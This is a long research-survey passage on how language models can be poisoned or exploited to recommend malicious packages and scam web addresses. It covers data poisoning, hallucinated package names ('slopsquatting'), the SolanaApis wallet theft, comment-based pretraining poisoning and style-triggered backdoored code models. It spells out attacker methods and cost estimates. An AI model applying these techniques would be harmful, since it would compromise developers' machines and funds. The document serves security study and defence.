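Before the attack, the GPT-2 autocompleter already ranked ECB among its top five suggestions in every test file, and poisoning moved it to first place. A clean model would almost never suggest a package name that the attacker has just made up, so poisoning would have to raise that name's rank further. The copy of Pythia could not have suggested such a name at all unless it occurred more than 50 times in the training data, because the model's vocabulary excluded rarer words.

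Modern models can spell any name from tokens, but they have to get every token right. If a name has four tokens and the model gives each a 90% probability, it writes the full name only 66% of the time. Otherwise it writes something else, perhaps a name that the attacker doesn't own. The library recommenders and the GPT-4 test suggest that attackers can overcome this problem, since in both cases the system promoted something that the researchers had chosen and that ordinary training would not have favoured.

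A new package name also has to compete with packages that developers already use. The leading package for a common task appears throughout a model's training data, in tutorials, forum answers and thousands of projects, and later measurements confirmed that language models strongly favour dominant libraries. Competition is toughest in an existing project, where the model's input can include the packages already in use. In one of Schuster and colleagues' examples, the autocompleter's second suggestion in a file mostly repeated the programmer's first choice. An attacker therefore has the best chance when a project needs a package for a new purpose. If the developer accepts the attacker's package, the model is then likely to suggest it again.

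In other ways a package name suits an attacker better than an insecure setting. Anyone who knows encryption can recognise ECB in a training file as a bad choice, but they cannot judge a package's code from its name. The package also need not exist when a model's developer collects the data. An attacker can plant the name and register it only after a finished model suggests it, so if the attack fails, the attacker has not had to build or expose any malware.

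Waiting to register the package name also has risks. Somebody else may register it first, or the registry may refuse it. Until the attacker registers it, every developer who follows the suggestion gets an installation error, which could draw attention to the name. Checking training data for packages missing from the registry might also reveal it, although companies' internal packages would cause many false alarms.

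The attacker's package must also do something useful, or developers won't keep it. A program that uses ECB passes ordinary tests because ECB does encrypt data. But a program would fail if the attacker's package lacked the functions the model calls, although the package's harmful code may already have run by then.

### Why a niche task is easier to capture

Planted examples compete with honest ones in the training data. Suppose a model only learns how often each package follows a certain kind of request. If the training data contains n honest examples of that request and m planted ones, the model gives the attacker's package a probability of m / (n + m). The attacker's package becomes the top suggestion only when m exceeds the number of examples for the most common honest package.

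The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The attacker plants 500 examples for each task.

| Task | Honest examples | Examples of the leading package | Probability of the attacker's package | Planted examples needed for first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 200,000 | 180,000 | 0.25% | 180,001 |
| Less common | 5,000 | 3,000 | 9% | 3,001 |
| Niche | 150 | 60 | 77% | 61 |

The same 500 examples hardly affect the popular task but dominate the niche one. But popular tasks have more users, which could make up for the low probability. If a million people ask for help with the popular task, a probability of 0.25% gives the attacker about 2,500 suggestions. A thousand requests for the niche task give about 770.

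This advantage disappears when the model's answers are less random. Software that runs a model usually has a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens. The attacker's package then appears in about eight of the million answers for the popular task, but in more than 900 of the thousand for the niche one.

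Schuster and colleagues' AES attack fits this pattern. Only 2% of their training repositories, or about 56, contained code that chose an AES mode. The 800 planted files outnumbered the legitimate files that did so, unless those repositories averaged more than 14 such files each. The attack's success is therefore weak evidence that 800 planted files could displace the leading package for a common task.

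Real models learn from related tasks as well as from how often an example appears. The order of training also matters, because fine-tuning can override what a model learned earlier from far more data.

### A model trained toward a false import

A later experiment did train a model to favor a chosen package name for a task with a dominant library. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned a dataset for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Many developers download such datasets from public sites to fine-tune their own models; one had 76,000 downloads a month.

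The researchers altered 200 of 20,000 code examples (1%), changing only the written reasoning, not the questions or the correct final answers. None of the 200 involved web scraping, the automatic collection of data from web pages. Yet when asked for web-scraping code, the fine-tuned model imported a made-up name instead of Beautiful Soup, a widely used Python library for the task. The attack had a 98% success rate.

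The attacker's examples displaced Beautiful Soup even though the model had been trained on more examples of it. The model had learned about the library mainly before fine-tuning, and the attacker's examples came last. A library's popularity may therefore protect it much less against a poisoned fine-tuning dataset than against a few hundred poisoned files in a huge pre-training collection.

Checking the answers would not have exposed the poisoned examples, because the answers were correct. Across their attacks, Chaudhari and colleagues found that filtering out improbable text did not work. Language models that graded the reasoning caught more poisoned examples, but only by also rejecting many clean ones. Training on the poisoned datasets also improved models' scores on standard math and science tests by 10 to 15%, which would encourage developers to use the datasets.

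The experiment measured the import line that the model wrote. A false import makes the program fail until somebody installs a package that provides it, so an attacker would also have to own the distribution name that the developer or coding agent then tries to install.

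## 2023–2025: the discovery that models invent package names

In 2023 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Vulcan Cyber, showed that attackers often don't need to poison a model's training data with a package name and hope that the model learns it. Models already recommend packages that nobody has published, and anyone can find these packages' names by asking ordinary programming questions.

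### Lanyado's first test

Lanyado (2023), in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, collected popular Stack Overflow questions on more than 40 subjects and sent the "how to" questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. After each answer, he asked for alternative packages. He then extracted the package names from the install commands and looked them up in the registry.

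More than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, led the model to name at least one unpublished package, as did more than 80 of 227 questions about Python. Together, that is at least 28% of the questions. Asking for more packages probably raised this share, because a model that has already named the obvious choices has fewer real ones left to name.

Lanyado also acted out an attack. He asked ChatGPT how to connect a Node.js program to the ArangoDB database, and it recommended a package called `arangodb`. The official package is `arangojs`, and `arangodb` did not exist on npm. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name. When installed, it sent the machine's name and the package's folder path to a server. In a separate conversation, ChatGPT recommended `arangodb` again. Lanyado played the victim himself, so this showed that the attack could work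 but not that strangers would install the package.

### An empty package with thousands of downloads

Lanyado repeated the test on a larger scale after moving to Lasso Security, another security company. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, his March 2024 report, covers 47,803 "how to" questions about five programming languages, which he put to four models. He instructed the models to say so if they did not know an answer. To see whether invented names recurred, he picked 20 questions that had produced one and asked each model every question 100 times.

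| Model | Answers with an invented package | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4 | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| Coral (Cohere) | 29.1% | 24.2% |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 64.5% | 14.0% |

Lanyado doesn't define the repeat rate exactly, but it seems to be the share of repeated questions that produced the same invented package. All four models had 215 invented names in common.

An attacker could not have registered all of these names. Go has no central registry and identifies packages by address, often on GitHub. Many of the invented addresses were under an existing user's account, where nobody else can publish. Microsoft's .NET registry reserves some name prefixes for their owners, including Microsoft and Google. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news report on the test, gives the exploitable share as 2.9% for Go and 21.2% for .NET. Python and Node.js offer much less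 protection.

One of the Python names was `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has a command-line tool with this name, but it comes with the package `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package as `huggingface-cli`. He also uploaded one under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. He reported more than 30,000 genuine downloads of `huggingface-cli` in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000, for about the same period.

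Companies had also copied the wrong name into their own material. The installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, included a step to install `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face itself used the package in one of its projects and removed it after Lanyado contacted the company.

SecurityWeek's *AI Hallucinated Packages Fool Unsuspecting Developers* attributes the downloads to AI recommendations, but Lanyado's test can't establish that. People could have guessed the package name from the command they type to start the tool, or copied it from instructions like Alibaba's. An automated build that follows such instructions may also download the package every time it runs, so thousands of downloads don't necessarily mean thousands of people. The test shows that a plausible name can attract many installs without advertising, and that one mistake in a project's instructions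 passes the name on to people who never asked a model.

### Slopsquatting

Lanyado called his technique "AI package hallucination". The usual name today, slopsquatting, combines "slop", slang for poor AI output, with "typosquatting". Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls that Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, suggested the word to him in April 2025 and that he then posted it on Mastodon. Gooding (2025) was already using it on 8 April, and Willison (2025) quoted Nesbitt's definition on his widely read blog on 12 April.

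The attacker first collects invented names as Lanyado did, and repeats the questions to see which names recur. The attacker then publishes a malicious package under one of these names and waits for another user or a coding agent to get the same name and install the package.

Larson and Nesbitt had been discussing a way to find the names of missing packages without questioning a model. When an installer requests a package that doesn't exist, the registry returns a 404 error and can record the request, so its logs show which missing packages people are trying to install. Tschacher had recommended in 2016 that registries search their logs for such mistakes. Nesbitt notes that the same logs would be just as useful to an attacker, and that he has heard them described as "toxic waste".

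### Sixteen models and 576,000 code samples

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) published the first large systematic measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three commercial OpenAI models and 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most were among the best code models on a public ranking in January 2024.

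Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions on 240 topics. For the other half, Spracklen and colleagues took the descriptions of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm and had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, turn each description into a request for code. Each model answered about 19,200 prompts in Python, and all except two Python-specialised models answered the same number in JavaScript. This produced 576,000 code samples.

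The researchers could not simply read the packages off the import lines, because an import name need not match the distribution name. They collected package names in three other ways:

- They searched the answers for install commands.
- They gave each code sample back to the model that had written it and asked which packages it needed.
- They gave the model the original prompt again and asked which packages would help with the task.

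The researchers compared all the names with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024, and counted a name as invented if it was missing. Attackers may have registered some invented names by then, and this method would count those as real.

Every model invented packages. The table shows the share of invented names among all the packages that nine of the models named.

| Model | Python | JavaScript |
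|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4 | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek 1B | 13.6% | 27.5% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek 33B | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 21.2% | 34.6% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.1% | 35.7% |

On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of these mentions (19.7%) were of packages that did not exist. Many of the invented names occurred more than once, so only 205,474 were distinct. Models that named a wider variety of packages also tended to invent more, while the OpenAI models mostly kept to well-known packages.

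### What the 19.7% measures

The 19.7% is a mention-level rate, the share of all package mentions that name an invented package. Many people misread it as a generation-level rate, the share of code samples that contain an invented package. If ten code samples name four packages each, and four of the forty names are invented, the mention-level rate is 10%. The generation-level rate is 10% if all four invented names are in one sample, but 40% if they are in four different samples.

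Lanyado counted answers that contained an invented package name, while Spracklen and colleagues counted the share of package names that were invented. This difference may explain much of the gap between their results, since Spracklen and colleagues describe his rates as four to six times higher than theirs. If an answer names five packages and each has an independent 4.05% chance of being invented (GPT-4's Python rate), the chance of at least one invented name is 1 − 0.9595⁵, or about 19%, compared with Lanyado's figure of 24.2% for GPT-4.

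Adding up the study's detailed results shows that only about 67,600 of the 2.23 million mentions, or 3%, came from install commands in the models' original answers, and that 13% of those were invented. The other 97% of mentions came from the two follow-up questions, which required the model to begin its reply with a package name even if the program it had written needed no outside packages.

A model in this position might name a module that comes with Python. Many such modules are not on PyPI, so a check against PyPI alone marks them as invented. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), wrongly counting standard modules as errors raised the average Python rate across eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. The rule that Spracklen and colleagues describe makes no exception for standard modules, so their Python rates may be too high for the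 same reason.

The total also depends on which models Spracklen and colleagues tested and how many packages each one named. CodeLlama 7B, CodeLlama 34B and MagiCoder 7B account for 42% of the invented mentions, and the three OpenAI models for less than 5%. The total therefore doesn't show how often newer models invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues called their models "already dated" in June 2025, and Churilov found much lower rates when he ran the same prompts on the models of 2026.

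### How often the same name returns

An invented name is useful to an attacker only if other users get it too. To test whether names recur, Spracklen and colleagues randomly chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and in some of the runs in the remaining 18%.

Most invented names therefore either recur consistently or appear only once, and an attacker can tell which by repeating the prompt a few times. The 43% applies only to prompts that had already produced an invented name, not to all prompts.

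The temperature settings may have made the invented names look more stable than they would be for ordinary users. In the main experiment, the open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7, but Spracklen and colleagues lowered it to 0.01 when asking for package names. At 0.01, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same question. If the repeat test used the same settings, they caused some of the perfect repetition. Lanyado's lower repeat rates, between 14% and 24%, may be closer to what users see, although he measured something slightly different.

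Even when a model repeats an invented name exactly, an attacker has to consider which model the victims use, because 81% of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models. This was true even though several of the models belonged to the same families and presumably shared much of their training data.

### Temperature, language and package age

Spracklen and colleagues also varied the temperature of four of the models, testing only Python. Raising the temperature of the OpenAI models from 0 to 1 made little difference, but raising it from 1 to 2, the maximum, sharply increased the rate of invented packages, to 8.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. The open models allow temperatures up to 5, and at the highest values they named more invented packages than real ones. Most users never choose such high temperatures, since the usual default is between 0.7 and 1.

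Spracklen and colleagues tried three common ways of preventing a model from picking unlikely tokens, and the rate of invented package names rose slightly. This is further evidence that the invented name is often the model's most likely answer.

The models invented packages more often in JavaScript (21.3% on average) than in Python (15.8%), and models with a high rate in one language usually had a high rate in the other.

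Spracklen and colleagues also compared questions and packages popular in 2023 with those popular earlier. All 16 models invented package names more often for the recent ones, by about 10% on average. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the summary and the rest of the discussion support the result given here. A model's training data contains nothing about packages that appeared after it was collected, and few examples of those that appeared shortly before.

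### Where the names come from

Spracklen described one cause of invented names in an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*. Each token of a name can sensibly follow the last even though no package has the full name. After the first few tokens, there may be no real package that begins that way, but the model still has to continue, so it completes the name with something plausible.

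An invented name can combine parts of real names. For example, `huggingface-cli` joins a company's name to an ending that many command-line tools share. Once the model has written the first part, the ending is likely to follow, especially because the training data contains the tool's command.

Other invented names apply a real naming convention where it doesn't hold. On npm, the packages for the databases MongoDB and Redis are called `mongodb` and `redis`, so `arangodb` was a reasonable guess. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found a similar pattern in Go. The models it tested gave addresses on GitHub, where Go packages are usually hosted, but more than half of those addresses led to repositories that didn't exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that many of the supposed crates, as Rust packages are called, were modules in Rust's standard library. It attributes this to patterns carried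 over from Python, where programs load built-in modules and outside packages in the same way.

Models also mistake import names for distribution names. The package `opencv-python`, for example, is imported as `cv2`. Writing `cv2` in an install command is a dangerous mistake, but in an import line it is correct, even if a careless test counts it as an error. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) found that, in a set of 1,134 code snippets, every name that looked invented was a correct import of `cv2` or `dateutil`. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a detection tool whose developers likewise traced most of its mistakes to mismatches between import and distribution names.

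Spracklen and colleagues looked for further sources of 76,489 distinct package names that the models had invented for Python. Of these, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages on npm. Eight other languages accounted for less than 1%. Only 0.17% had once been on PyPI and since disappeared, which contradicts Lanyado's early suggestion that outdated training data might be an important cause.

They also measured how many characters one would have to add, delete or replace to turn each invented name into the nearest real one.

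| Changes needed | Share of invented Python names |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

Nesbitt and others cite the middle group as the 38% of invented names that are "similar" to real ones. But PyPI had 573,000 packages at the time, so a short name can be within five changes of a real one by chance. Only the first group resembles ordinary typos, so a registry check for misspellings of popular packages would miss most invented names.

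Some names that look invented may belong to companies' internal packages. Nesbitt points out that training data can include these names because companies sometimes expose their code by accident. If a model repeats such a name and an attacker registers it, the model might recommend the malicious package to the company's own developers. This would combine slopsquatting with dependency confusion. Nesbitt called the idea speculative in December 2025 and knew of no real case at the time.

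Models can often identify the package names they have just invented as invalid. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own answers, but CodeLlama called most names valid. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B answered one question with both real and invented packages, and attributes such errors to an unreliable boundary between the two. Judging a finished name is easier than producing one because the model can process the whole name before it answers.

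### Model size and coding skill

The differences between models raise the question of whether larger or more capable ones are safer. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust. The researchers combined 13 coding tasks with seven ways of asking and ran each combination five times, which gave 455 answers per model in each language. They measured the generation-level rate, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Spracklen and colleagues.

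The table shows eight of the models. HumanEval is a standard test of 164 short programming problems.

| Model | Size (billion weights) | HumanEval score | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 200 (estimate) | 92.1% | 5.4% |
| Nemotron-Llama-3.1 | 70 | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 80.5% | 22.8% |
| Mamba-Codestral | 7 | 75.0% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 72.6% | 15.2% |
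| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | 61.6% | 32.1% |
| Granite-3.0 | 8 | 52.4% | 37.9% |
| StarCoder2 | 15 | 46.3% | 24.4% |

Larger models tended to invent fewer packages. The correlation between the rate of invented packages and the logarithm of model size was −0.59, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The rate correlated more strongly with scores on the coding test HumanEval (−0.79), but less strongly with scores on MBPP, another coding test (−0.29).

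A model's size alone doesn't reliably predict how often it invents package names. Llama-3.1-70B invented them more often than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Nemotron, a version of Llama-3.1-70B that Nvidia trained further, invented them at about a thirteenth of Llama-3.1-70B's rate. This suggests that the later stages of training can matter more than size.

Models built specifically for coding had an average rate of 27%, compared with 14% for general ones. Krishna and colleagues conclude that this difference is probably not real. They tested only 11 models, and the difference was statistically significant only in JavaScript. When they left out GPT-4o, it was no longer significant there either.

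Their absolute rates call for caution, because they compared the names in import lines with the registry's list of packages. This can penalise correct Python code, since an import name such as `cv2` can differ from the package's name. In Rust they also counted any name followed by `::`, which can be a standard module as well as a crate. These choices may explain why JavaScript had the lowest rate in their test (15%, against 23% for Python and 25% for Rust), although it did worse than Python in the study by Spracklen and colleagues. Another possible reason, which Krishna and colleagues suggest, is that npm has so many packages that an invented name is more likely to exist already.

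Some of the tasks also named products that don't exist, and models invented packages almost twice as often on those tasks. A user who misremembers a product's name could therefore cause a model to invent a package.

### From a repeated name to installs

None of these studies measured how many people install a package because a model invented its name. A rough calculation shows what the number depends on:

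expected installs = questions per month × share of answers with the name × share of those answers that lead to an install × months the package stays online

In the starting case below, 20% of answers contain the name, which is close to the repeat rate Lanyado found for GPT-4. The three-month period matches the length of his `huggingface-cli` test. All other values are invented for illustration. The calculation assumes that Lanyado's rate, which he measured by repeating identical questions, also applies to real users, who word theirs differently. It also assumes that everyone uses the same model and that the model keeps giving the name after the attacker registers it.

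| Case | Questions per month | Answers with the name | Answers that lead to an install | Months online | Expected installs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,000 | 20% | 25% | 3 | 300 |
| The name returns every time | 2,000 | 100% | 25% | 3 | 1,500 |
| Different wording usually avoids the name | 2,000 | 2% | 25% | 3 | 30 |
| Coding agents install most suggestions | 2,000 | 20% | 90% | 3 | 1,080 |
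| The registry removes the package after a week | 2,000 | 20% | 25% | 0.25 | 25 |
| Rare question, removal after a week | 10 | 20% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In the last case, the attacker has only about a 12% chance of getting any installs. But registering a package is free, and an attacker who registers 200 such names can expect 25 installs, as many as from the popular name in the row above. However, publishing hundreds of packages at once is more likely to attract the registry's attention, which would shorten the time they stay online.

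## 2025–2026: planted web content in the output of production models

In the laboratory attacks, researchers put poisoned examples directly into the training data, whereas an outside attacker can only publish material on the web and hope that a company collects it. The best evidence on whether hostile web content already affects production models (those offered to the public) concerns web addresses rather than packages.

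### Malicious packages in staged prompts

*Hallucinating AI Hijacking Attack* (Noever and McKee, 2024) was an early attempt to show that models recommend known malware. Noever and McKee took packages that security companies had identified as malicious on npm, PyPI and other registries, and asked a model for step-by-step instructions for a project using each one. The model explained how to install the package and wrote a short example program.

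Noever and McKee's package prompts named the compromised library, so the user had already chosen it. The answers show only that the model gave no warning, although Noever and McKee describe this as the model suggesting the library. The answers are single examples, so they don't show how often the model omits a warning.

They are also weak evidence that the model had learned about the malware. The model's example programs called functions with placeholder names like `some_functionality`. A model that had learned the package's documentation could have used the real names.

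Noever and McKee also prompted the model for a program that used a ship-tracking service, and the model made up a web address for the service. They note that the address came directly from the user's wording. This tendency complicates later studies too.

### The stolen wallet key

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 after running code from ChatGPT. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the conversation. The trader wanted a script to buy a token on the Solana blockchain. ChatGPT first wrote a script for a different blockchain, then a harmless general one for Solana. The trader replied that the script had to buy through pump.fun, a popular trading platform.

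Pump.fun has no official API (a service that programs can call over the web) for such purchases. ChatGPT's next script used a site called SolanaApis and sent it the private key of the trader's wallet, the secret that gives full control over the money inside. Legitimate services never ask for this key, because the user's own program can sign a transaction without sharing the key.

The script failed at first, and the trader debugged it with ChatGPT several times without noticing the problem. The thief emptied the wallet within 30 minutes of the script working. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the trader had used his main wallet and blamed haste for the mistake. *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* (Azuma, 2024) reports that a wallet suspected to be the thief's had received more than $100,000.

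Yu Xian, the founder of the security company SlowMist, called the case "AI poisoning", and Azuma blamed contaminated training data. But an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the victim's screenshot included a list of sources, which suggests that ChatGPT found the site through a web search. Yu said the domain was only two months old. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had training data up to October 2023, according to Chen and colleagues. If the victim was using that model, it could not have learned the address in training. The case looks like retrieval poisoning, which Chen and colleagues exclude from their measurements.

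Someone had certainly planted the site. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories that promoted it, some from fake accounts with photos, biographies and a coding history. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of having been built with AI coding tools.

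Netcraft concludes that the attacker designed the accounts to get into AI training data. But convincing repositories also fool people and search engines, so they don't show whom the attacker was targeting. Chen and colleagues add that the scam's documentation closely matched the trader's request, since both mentioned buying tokens, Solana and Pump.fun. No legitimate service offered such a simple method, so the fake one had little competition.

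### From scam sites to programming requests

Chen and colleagues then tested whether models write scam addresses into code without searching the web. They started with about 307,000 entries from two public blocklists, one from the wallet maker MetaMask and one from the security company PhishFort. Of these entries, 28,570 still led to readable pages.

A program extracted the visible text of each page, and a language model turned it into short programming requests. The researchers told this model to write requests that used several of the page's keywords and would lead another model to that page. Three models wrote requests, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 answered them with code.

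The researchers extracted the web addresses from the code and checked them with three detection services. They counted an address as malicious if any service flagged it. This rule catches more scams than requiring the services to agree, but it produces more false alarms, such as flagging a legitimate site that criminals had briefly hijacked.

About 265,000 requests produced 1.06 million programs, and roughly 44,000 of these contained a malicious address. The rate averaged 4.24% across the twelve pairings of request writer and code writer, and ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%. Chen and colleagues say in their conference slides that the 4.24% applies to topics that scammers often exploit, so it does not estimate the risk for an average programming request.

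For 3,150 requests, all four models wrote a malicious address. Chen and colleagues selected 1,377 of these requests as a harder test for newer models, after three members of the team had checked that each was a normal coding request. About half concerned cryptocurrency, and the rest covered topics including online shops, travel and finance. The table shows how often seven models from 2025 wrote a malicious address.

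| Model | All 1,377 requests | The 637 requests that every model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 49.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is low in large part because its content filter blocked 40% of the requests. On the requests that every model answered, its rate is only slightly lower than GPT-5's, and the difference could be due to chance.

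These rates are far above 4.24% because the researchers chose requests that had already misled four models. When they reran GPT-4o on the same requests in November 2025, its rate fell to 50% from 100%, which the selection had guaranteed. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Chance may also have contributed, since a hosted model can give different answers to the same request.

Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check every address lowered its rate from 50% to 29%. General-purpose safety filters did worse. The best of the three that Chen and colleagues tested flagged only 8.4% of the malicious programs.

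### Recall or guesswork

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models absorbed scam content from their training data. As evidence, they report that the four original models, trained by three companies, had 2,029 malicious domains in common, nearly 60% of an average model's total. The models also wrote malicious addresses that were on neither blocklist, and MetaMask confirmed 62 of these sites as scams.

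But the 2,029 shared domains don't prove that the models memorized them. Many of the requests named the scam service, and a model can often guess a web address from a name, so different models given the same name will often produce the same one. In the paper's worked example, the request was for a script that used the API of YoMix.IO, a service that hides where Bitcoin came from. All four models used the service's name as the domain, although the site on the blocklist had a different domain. Grok Code Fast 1 later did the same and added a comment that the address was an assumption to check against the service's documentation.

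GPT-4.1 models readily guessed web addresses in a test by Netcraft. When asked for the login pages of 50 brands, they gave 97 domains, 28 of which were unregistered, parked or inactive.

A control experiment could test whether the model memorized the scam addresses or guessed them from the scams' names. Researchers could replace each name with an invented one and count how often the model still writes an address of the same form. They could also look for correct addresses that the name doesn't predict, such as those with an unusual ending, and leave out domains registered after the model's training data ended.

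Some of the scam addresses probably came from training data, since the models learned from much of the public web. This could happen without anyone targeting a model, because the programs that collect training data may pick up pages that scammers wrote for human victims. A model could even learn a scam address from a public blocklist that warns against it.

These rates also do not apply to packages, because a program can contact a web address directly but can use a package only if the registry still has it or someone has already installed it. A closer test for packages would start from a list of known malicious ones and ask models for help with the tasks those packages claim to perform, without naming the packages. Later tests found that some models still name malware packages that the registries have removed.

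### From a comment section to the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's web page would survive the collection and filtering of training data. Their HalfLife analysis multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step has succeeded:

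P(included) = P(the page takes comments) × P(the comment survives text extraction) × P(the page passes the filters)

Researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and found comment sections on 3.4%. In copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, then ran a tool that extracts a page's main text. The tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

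For the third, they used the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed rules about features such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a check for English text, and 47.1% of the pages that passed that check also passed a quality check. Overall, 5.5% of the pages put through these filters passed all three.

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. At 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 into the dataset.

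Most of those pages have no comment section, and an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 successful comments. Posting them would take some work because only 23% of the pages with comment sections had a form that anyone could use without an account. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments. Graf and colleagues simulated the attack instead of posting on real sites, so their estimate doesn't include those losses.

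The figure of 250 may also be too low for promoting a package, which has to compete with more honest text than a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase. The estimate covers only comments on web pages, while the SolanaApis attacker relied heavily on GitHub repositories, which may pass through different filters.

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a test of this practice, 65% of planted claims that one brand was better than another survived, but only about 1% of planted gibberish did. A plain sentence recommending a package would probably survive about as often as the brand claims.

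Graf and colleagues also trained small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured one brand in each of three pairs, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave the favoured brand's answer a higher probability. For the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens raised that share from 52.5% to 63.7%, and poisoning 0.1% raised it to 71.5%.

Most of the effect disappeared after the models were trained further on clean data to follow instructions. The largest model then favoured the brand 53.6% and 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that product preferences survived later training.

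### Publishing a poisoned model

An attacker can avoid the filters by publishing a finished model. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open code models to write insecure code only when the developer's existing code had a certain layout. Their main trigger was the style of Yapf, an automatic Python formatter, so a developer who uses Yapf supplies the trigger without knowing it. The attacker would publish the model on a site such as Hugging Face and advertise it as secure.

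The researchers first trained each model on real code in five styles to teach it to tell them apart. They then used about 13,600 to 32,700 examples for each security weakness, half insecure code in the Yapf style and half secure code not in that style.

The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the top open code model on one ranking in May 2025. With the trigger, the poisoned model wrote code that failed to check its input properly in 95% of test cases, compared with 3% without it. On randomly chosen real programs, which often had little to do with the weakness, the rates were 47% and 1%. Telling the model to write secure code made almost no difference. The poisoned versions scored 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points lower on HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

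The five targets were poor input checking and four weaknesses that let an outsider reach private files, run system commands, put scripts into web pages or alter database queries. None was a dependency, but the method might also work with an import line, since Chaudhari and colleagues had already trained a model to import a false package. However, Tran and colleagues controlled every fine-tuning example, so their success is weak evidence of what planted web pages can do.

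### Accident, attack or popularity

A model may recommend a harmful package or website because it learned from material that criminals wrote for human victims, or from material that someone planted to influence models. It may also recommend a package because it was popular with honest developers before an attacker took over its owner's account.

Before comparing these explanations, an investigator should repeat the request once with web search turned off and once with the product's name replaced by an invented one. If the recommendation disappears without search, it probably came from a page the search had retrieved. If the model produces a similar name or address for the invented product, the original was probably a guess.

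If the recommendation does come from training, the documents that mention the package or site can help to identify the cause.

| Explanation | Likely sources in the training data | Effect of removing documents from linked accounts and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental contamination | Scam pages, copied malware, warnings and blocklists | Little change, unless one group wrote most of the pages |
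| Deliberate poisoning | Similar texts from new or linked accounts, worded like developers' requests | The recommendation becomes much rarer |
| Popularity | Projects and tutorials by many unrelated people over several years | Little change |

Retraining can show which documents are responsible, but not why someone wrote them. A scammer who floods GitHub with fake projects to fool developers leaves much the same traces as one who wants to fool a model. Pages that show different text to crawlers than to people, or the attacker's own messages, would be stronger evidence of intent.

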